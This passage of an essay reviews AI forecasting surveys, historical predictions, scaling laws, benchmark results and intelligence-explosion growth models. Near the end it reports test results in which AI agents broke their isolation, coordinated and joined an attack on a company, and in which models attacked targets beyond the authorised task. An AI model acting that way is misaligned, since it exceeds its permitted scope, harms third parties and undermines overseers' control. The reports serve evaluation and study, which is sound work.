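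The superintelligence figures are also easy to misread. Multiplying medians is not strictly valid, but it gives a rough idea of what the respondents believed. If there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and then a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within 30 years, the chance of getting both by 2070 is

$$0.50 \times 0.75 \approx 0.38$$

plus something for the cases in which human-level AI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows quickly. So the survey doesn't show that these experts thought superintelligence more likely than not by 2070. For the most-cited authors, the same sum gives 25 per cent by 2080. Their superintelligence is also less demanding than Good's machine, because it only has to surpass people in most professions.

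Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and let people choose several. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48 per cent. Fewer people chose the three that today's language models mainly depend on: artificial neural networks (40 per cent), faster hardware (37 per cent) and large datasets (36 per cent).

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. It contacts researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences or, since 2023, in one journal. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" in the demanding sense, which covers every task. It separately asks when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

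| Survey | Responses | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

To get these dates, the researchers ask each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. They fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, showing how likely that person thinks the event is by year $t$, and then average the curves of all $n$ respondents:

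$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The date in the table is the year when $F(t)$ reaches one half, which may not be any respondent's own estimate. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half were certain it would never happen, the date would be 2035, although nobody thought the odds were even.

The date for all tasks hardly moved for six years. A late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) also gave 2060. The AI Impacts date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions, so the new sample doesn't explain the change.

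AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, almost two years after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. They think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

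The gap between tasks and occupations is a more serious problem. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the latest survey, respondents put the date for occupations 56 years after the date for tasks, and the gap was larger in all the earlier surveys. The occupation question requires respondents to think about a truck driver and a surgeon first, which may make full automation seem harder. Some may also have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks.

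Other details of the wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

Respondents gave their oddest answers about their own work. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but expected AI researchers to keep their jobs for 109 years. Respondents from North America gave 74 and 124 years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. If that were right, Good's machine that designs better machines would arrive near the end of automation. But by 2026, AI companies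 were already using AI for much of their programming.

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument for this had about an even chance of being broadly right. In all three surveys, the median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence, even though ChatGPT had changed when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive.

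### Language tasks just before ChatGPT

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the surveys also included 32 smaller milestones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give the 2016 forecasts. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared both the 2016 and the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by early 2023. These are the main language tasks:

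| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Happened, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
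| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

(The 2016 dates come from the averaged curves and the 2022 dates from Alexander's medians, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. He gives 2023 as the 2016 forecast for essays and therefore calls it exactly right.)

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five new milestones, which the respondents had put between four and ten years away. The respondents had also given future dates for things that AI could already do. For example, they expected that no program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though one had beaten a former winner in 2019. They may have assumed that such questions meant something harder than what AI had already done, but that wouldn't explain their errors on the five new milestones.

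The judges were arguably generous to ChatGPT. The milestone for simple factual questions requires the system to find its answers on the internet, but the first version could not do this and often made facts up. Even if the 2022 dates in the last column were a year or two later, most of the 2022 forecasts would still be too late.

Researchers were too optimistic about some tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within about three years and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within six. Neither had happened when Alexander wrote. Counting the Angry Birds forecast as a miss may be unfair, because they were forecasting what a good laboratory could do if it tried, and few laboratories had much reason to try.

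Forecasting specialists also underestimated language models. In a post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to write, there are results from a 2021 contest for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They had to predict the best scores on two tests by June 2022:

| Test | Best score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
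| MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | About 7% | 13% | 50% |

The organiser, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did.

### Two audits of old predictions

Surveys began too late to show much about the early decades, so researchers have also collected published predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 of them, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI.

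This seems to show that people pick a convenient number of years rather than work out a date. Twenty years is soon enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will check soon. But the collection isn't a representative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in a later version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close group copy one another's dates, so 20 similar forecasts may reflect only a few independent opinions. Copying less easily explains why the early scientists and the later futurists, some thirty years apart, predicted similar waits.

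Muehlhauser also asked whether early AI researchers were as overconfident as people now say. He thinks some were. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy started his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. But others were careful. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a period when people and computers would think together before machines could do much alone. He wrote in 1960 that this period might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

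According to Muehlhauser, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because they remembered the failed forecasts. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that captured specialist knowledge for businesses. So for most of the period since the 1950s, few experts were promising human-level AI, contrary to the common story that experts have promised it again and again.

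Michie's 1972 poll supports Muehlhauser's view, since only about a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. The poll is weaker evidence of what people expected in 1960, because by 1972 the respondents had seen translation research lose its funding and could have read Dreyfus's criticism of AI.

### Too early in the 1960s, too late around 2020

The best-known forecasters of the 1960s, such as Simon and Minsky, gave dates that were decades too early, and in 2022 researchers gave dates for language tasks that were years too late. Both errors could come from a habit of choosing dates that feel comfortably far away. Someone who always predicts that a hard but possible task will take five years will be too early while the methods are poor and too late once they are good.

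Alexander tested this on the milestones. If researchers had real dates in mind, those dates should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 unless they had learned something new, but if they only thought of each milestone as a certain number of years away, the dates should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, so the habit of naming a fixed distance seems to explain about half of the result. It doesn't fit the answers to the main AI Impacts question, where the distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 18 in 2024.

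Another explanation is that neither group had a rule connecting the size of a system to what it could do. In the 1960s, researchers saw programs succeed on small problems and didn't know how much harder the large ones would be. Around 2020, they saw neural networks do mediocre work and couldn't tell how large the networks would get or how much the added size would improve them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. Companies exceeded that range years before 2030. People who underestimate spending by this much will probably underestimate the results too.

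Not knowing what larger systems could do is probably the better explanation, because it also fits the cases where forecasters did well. In mid-2022, after seeing how far the 2021 forecasts had missed, Steinhardt predicted the next year's scores on both tests fairly accurately. Epoch AI, a research group, reports similar success in a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They had recent trends to extend, and their median forecasts were close on most tests:

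| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

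Forecasters expected too much on only one test, SWE-bench Verified, and the test itself may have been faulty. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A program that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84 per cent.

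These forecasts looked only one year ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate longer ones would be. People who predict next year's scores well may also still be wrong about what the scores mean. Half of the 421 people expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but they predicted the test scores no better than those who expected it later.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now give dates from 2028 to the middle of the century, but they mean different things by human-level AI. Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, has a question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first general AI system. According to Alexander, the forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again and then dropped sharply in April 2022. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032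 for the harder one.

Alexander wrote in 2023 that AI able to do anything humans can was 10 to 40 years away. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he now gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, which is a less demanding standard.

Some forecasters have gone back to extrapolating a single quantity, as Moravec did. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, want to know when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They used to extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. If that number is $u$ today, the required number is $u^*$, and $u - 1$ doubles every $T$ years, the wait is

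$$T \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}$$

If programmers worked 1.5 times as fast today and the required speed-up were 9, the wait would be four doubling times. The formula has the same form as the one for computers catching up with brains. It also has a similar weakness, because the required speed-up, $u^*$, is a guess. Their dates became slightly earlier in August 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. To count as AGI, the AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

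News reports tend to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the first question. Again treating the medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

so the year with an even chance is later than 2050. This is also later than the 2042 of the AI Impacts respondents, although their definition includes physical work. The need for most of the panel to agree may account for some of the difference.

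In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes from recent test results that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 made the same error. The underestimate is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but it doesn't show how much earlier, because high test scores may be easier to reach than good performance in every occupation.

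In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, gives the results. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. But 52 per cent thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent believed both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI already existed or would arrive within about five years. Nearly 6 per cent, or about six people, thought superintelligence already existed.

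## What language models showed about the early picture

Researchers can now test machines that resemble the one Good described in 1965, so they can check his expectations, and those of later writers, one at a time.

### Training by prediction, then by reward

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, it learns to predict text. After this stage, it continues passages rather than following instructions. If someone types a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

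In the second stage, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. For less clear-cut questions, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train another network to predict which one people would prefer. In a simple version of the method, the computer changes the connection strengths in proportion to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log p$$

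Here $r$ is the reward for an answer, $b$ is the average reward for that question, and $\nabla \log p$ is the direction of change that most increases the probability of the answer. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each right answer with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a weight of 0.25, without anyone having to show the model a correct solution.

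### What the 2020 results made measurable

Good had no theory of how a small network's results would change in a large one. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied a rule for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many networks and found that the average prediction error $L$ depends on the computation $C$ used in training, roughly as

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

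where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, provided that developers also increase the size of the network and the amount of text suitably. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that this and later studies found smooth curves over more than six factors of ten. Good had expected progress only after "many people have talked big, and others have built small", and developers could now use small networks to predict the error of large ones.

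The curve doesn't show which abilities come with a smaller error. If the typical next fragment has a probability of 1 in 16, an 11 per cent reduction in the error raises this only to about 1 in 12. But GPT-3, which OpenAI presented that May, had 175 billion connection strengths, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and it could do things that smaller models could not. After seeing a few examples in its input, it added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, while a version with 13 billion connection strengths did so only about half the time. Nobody could have measured this earlier, because nobody had trained a language model that large.

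### A vast parallel network

The most capable systems so far are huge neural networks with many components working at once, as Good expected. He was less accurate about how closely they would have to resemble a brain. Five billion nerve cells with 2,000 connections each would have $10^{13}$ connections, nearly sixty times as many as GPT-3. Engineers also built these systems without his radio links, central controller and subassemblies.

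He thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine's components idle. Some recent models use only a small part of the network at a time to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion connection strengths but uses about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. The chips still stay busy because they process many fragments at once.

Good also wanted the network to have an ordinary computer "at its beck and call", along with a large, slow installation for looking things up. Language models now write and run programs and search the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, played an unfamiliar maze game with access to a computer. It wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, then checked its predictions against the game. Good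 expected the computer to do the work that people could reduce to formal rules, but here the network worked out the rules itself.

### Learned meaning and fluent language

Good expected a network with senses and limbs to learn what words mean. He also considered a purely linguistic account of meaning for machines with "few robotic properties", in which a statement's meaning is the set of all statements equivalent to it, but he thought this far too unwieldy to use. GPT-3 had no senses or limbs, and it learned much more from text alone than Good had expected a machine could.

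Not everyone agrees that these models learn meaning. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages passing through it. When one islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected words with things. Later models do give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that people had already written plenty of such advice, but it is harder to explain in the same way how a model wins games nobody has described to it. Their argument may still be right about what it takes to understand a word, but it was a poor guide to what a system trained on text could do.

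Fluent language also arrived surprisingly early. Good wanted it so that a teacher could instruct the machine quickly, and he suspected that scientific imagination might depend on it. Barnett (2023) recalls in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that in 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general.

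### A child's education

Turing and Good both wanted to educate a machine like a child. Proudfoot (2017) describes the robots that some researchers hoped to build from this idea, which would point, smile, recognise a carer's face and learn to tell themselves apart from others. Developers instead train language models on adult writing from the start. Good also planned for demonstrations and rewards to come before conversation, whereas developers usually teach the model language first and add rewards afterwards.

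GPT-3 also received far more teaching than Good thought a person could absorb. He put the limit at ten million statements in a lifetime. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion fragments of text, and if a statement takes 30 fragments, that is ten billion statements, or a thousand times Good's limit.

A teacher can explain a new task to a language model in ordinary words, as Good hoped, and the model can often do it straight away. But the model's connection strengths normally stay the same while people use it, so unlike a child, it loses the lesson by the next conversation unless someone saves it as text.

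Good expected that most of the struggle would be building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. He was wrong that this had to come first, since language models could write essays without any of an ape's skill at climbing or handling objects. He may still be right that those skills are harder to build.

### The seed AI and the single oracle

Yudkowsky's carefully written seed AI resembles today's systems less than Good's network does. In 2000 he dismissed the idea of building AI from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, but that is a fairly good summary of GPT-3. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, write that developers now "cultivate" their models, and that we don't know how the ability to reason came out of predicting the next word. A model contains billions of numbers and no readable design to improve. The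 part of Yudkowsky's plan that held up was his expectation that AI would be useful for programming early on.

Good was half right to expect a single oracle. One model can translate, write programs and play games, so developers don't need a separate machine for each task. But many companies have their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can run the ones whose developers publish the connection strengths. Each model also runs as many copies at once. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Good had expected linked machines to cooperate, but he imagined them under United Nations control.

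### How short was the passage?

In 1958 Good expected machines to go from poor to excellent very quickly. METR measures progress by how long tasks take skilled people. It fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ is how steeply success falls off with longer tasks, and $h$ is the model's "time horizon". A task of length $h$ gives a 50 per cent chance of success. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, with no obvious point at which useless machines became useful.

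In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for an employee. If $k = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of four hours or less.

Progress on very hard mathematics looks more sudden. The 50 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* can take experts weeks. When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Later models scored 13, 19, 31 and 38 per cent, and in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The earlier scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all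 levels of the test (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

OpenAI paid for the test and has seen many of the problems and solutions, which raises Good's worry about hollow victories, but memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it hadn't. Astra missed only about 2 per cent of the problems, so it must have solved all or nearly all of those OpenAI hadn't seen.

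Astra did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AIs on 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per question for each AI. An AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. This is far from mastering mathematics, but a human expert given a few hundred dollars' worth of time per question would probably solve none.

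ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much a score can depend on the test conditions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize connects a model to the games through a program called a harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table gives some of Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

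| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra did better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what the model can retain rather than how long it reasons. OpenAI had already complained about this in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although those scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

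ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has figured out how a game works. This could explain why scores on one kind of task jump while METR's broader measure rises steadily.

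Good was right that machines could go from poor to excellent quickly, at least on particular tests. We still can't check his claim that doubling the cost would turn a human-level machine into an ultraintelligent one, because people disagree about whether anyone has built a human-level machine. Companies have far more than doubled their spending since GPT-3, and none has produced a machine that far surpasses every person at everything.

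### Did the old theories misdescribe the danger?

Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers expected two separate difficulties. People would have to specify their values precisely enough for a machine to use, and also make the machine pursue them. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional picture of AI.

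GPT-4 rarely makes such mistakes. It usually does what people mean, and if someone asks whether an outcome would be good, it answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI thought, since a program could use a language model to judge each outcome. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. The hard part, he said, was getting values into its preferences, and their complexity made this harder. He compared better prediction to better ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, useful parts that wouldn't solve the main problem. He also said that nobody had predicted GPT-4, so the old explanations weren't written with it in mind.

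Another critic pointed out that a very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody thinks this would solve any part of the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI that makes the decision.

Soares objected that answering everyday moral questions isn't enough, because the machine needs a goal that stays good even when something extremely capable pursues it as far as possible. If the next models were trained only on text written up to 1990 and asked what ultraintelligent machines in Good's sense should do, he didn't expect them to give an indirect answer, such as working out what people would want if they knew more.

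I think Barnett is right about how the old examples read. Anyone who learned about AI from the story of the broom would have expected machines to take instructions too literally, and language models seldom do. But how today's models follow ordinary requests doesn't show what a much more capable system would do, so the replies are right that he leaves the larger problem open.

Tests in 2026 gave mixed evidence about whether models stay within their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in simulated networks with some safeguards off. The Next Web reported that it completed an attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with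 6.3 per cent for Sol. Because the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, neither reliably predicts how a model will behave elsewhere. Attacking an extra target also looks different from misunderstanding a request to fill a cauldron, though the results don't show why the models did it.

### Matthews and the sceptics

Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* makes a broader case for the early theorists. As a journalist in 2015, Matthews went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He left worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people from global poverty and animal welfare, and published an article saying so. In 2026 he wrote that he had obviously been wrong.

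He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination. In 2015 the case for powerful AI depended on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. He still thinks this method is risky, but says it worked "shockingly well" here.

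Matthews says the people he met saw that AI might matter enormously and improve quickly. He doesn't say they knew how it would work, and the comparison with seed AI suggests that some didn't. His evidence is selective, because he names three people from the conference who later became influential and admits that he has forgotten others. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of work on AI risk. To his credit, he plainly admits his old mistake.

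El Louadi, by contrast, argues that sixty years after Good's paper nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or a machine with strategic aims of its own, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from job losses and the power of a few companies. As evidence of diminishing returns, he notes that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

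The MMLU figures are weak evidence because scores can't exceed 100 and the best models were already close to 90. On FrontierMath Tier 4, which still had room for improvement, the best score rose by more than 90 points in the fourteen months after July 2025. El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025, so he couldn't have seen most of this. He also reads the smooth scaling curves as a sign that no sudden change is coming, but those curves measure prediction error, and GPT-3's arithmetic improved abruptly even as its prediction error fell smoothly. His complaint about concentrated power doesn't depend on these arguments and would matter just as much if superintelligence were close.

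### Whether AGI is already here

Some people think language models already count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that future generations would see the models of that time as the first real examples of AGI, much as we regard the slow, unreliable machines of the 1940s as the first general-purpose computers. Barnett, looking back on his post a year later, also called language models general AIs.

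El Louadi and Ben Romdhane say that generative AI, which produces text and images, is still narrow. They define narrow AI as AI for precise tasks, and their examples include chess, medical diagnosis and "text processing". Whether a language model is narrow then depends on whether text processing is one task. People can express a legal argument, a computer program or a proof as text, so a system that produces all of these has a far wider range than a chess program, even if it looks like it does one task because it only ever produces the next fragment. Today's models still fall short of their definition of AGI, which requires AI to do any cognitive task a person can. These systems seem to belong somewhere in the wide gap between the two definitions.

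ARC Prize cares more about learning than about the range of tasks. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Although Astra surpassed the human standard for efficiency in ARC Prize's games, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize thinks an AGI should also be able to solve them in the Standard harness.

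Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gap in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They divided the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, such as mathematics, reasoning and vision, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the scores for individual areas are informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Developers can partly compensate by saving notes or old reasoning outside the network, as the Provider Adapter does. That was enough for games people can finish in minutes, but a new employee has to keep learning for months.

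## Whether machines that improve machines produce an explosion

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines than people can. Whether one follows depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Mathematical models show what an explosion requires, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure how close AI companies are to one.

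### The simplest growth model

Let $S$ be the ability of the best machines. If machines help to improve machines, the simplest model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kS^p$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability grows. $k$ sets the initial pace, and $p$ determines how much ability speeds up further gains. If $p = 0$, better machines improve no faster than worse ones. If $p = 1$, machines that are twice as able improve twice as fast, and if $p = 2$, four times as fast.

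Suppose that ability starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.1 a year. The solution is

$$S = \left(1 + (1-p)kt\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

or $S = e^{kt}$ when $p = 1$. The three cases below differ enormously after 20 years, but not after ten.

| $p$ | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Infinite |

Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely able. The model with $p = 1.5$ must stop being accurate before year 20, but by the time it does, the machines may already be hundreds of times as able as they were at the start.

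When $p = 1$, growth is exponential, which isn't explosive by itself. A post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

### Why $p$ might be high or low

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models get a value for $p$. They start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

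$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each one is. The number $\lambda$ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, while $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

If people do all the research, $L$ doesn't depend on $S$, so $p$ is $1 - \beta$, which is less than 1. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and that $S$ measures how efficiently the AI uses them. Doubling $S$ then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. $L$ grows in proportion to $S$, and

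$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

So there is an explosion if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Strictly speaking, this would be an explosion in the amount of machine labour, not intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

The equation includes only researchers and ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists what else AI research needs. Researchers must test their ideas in experiments, which take time and a lot of computing power. They also need data, computing power for the final training run, and perhaps people with good judgement about what to try. If any of these stays scarce, adding more or better AI researchers achieves less and less, and $p$ falls.

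A bottleneck can also stop an explosion that has already begun. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Chalmers

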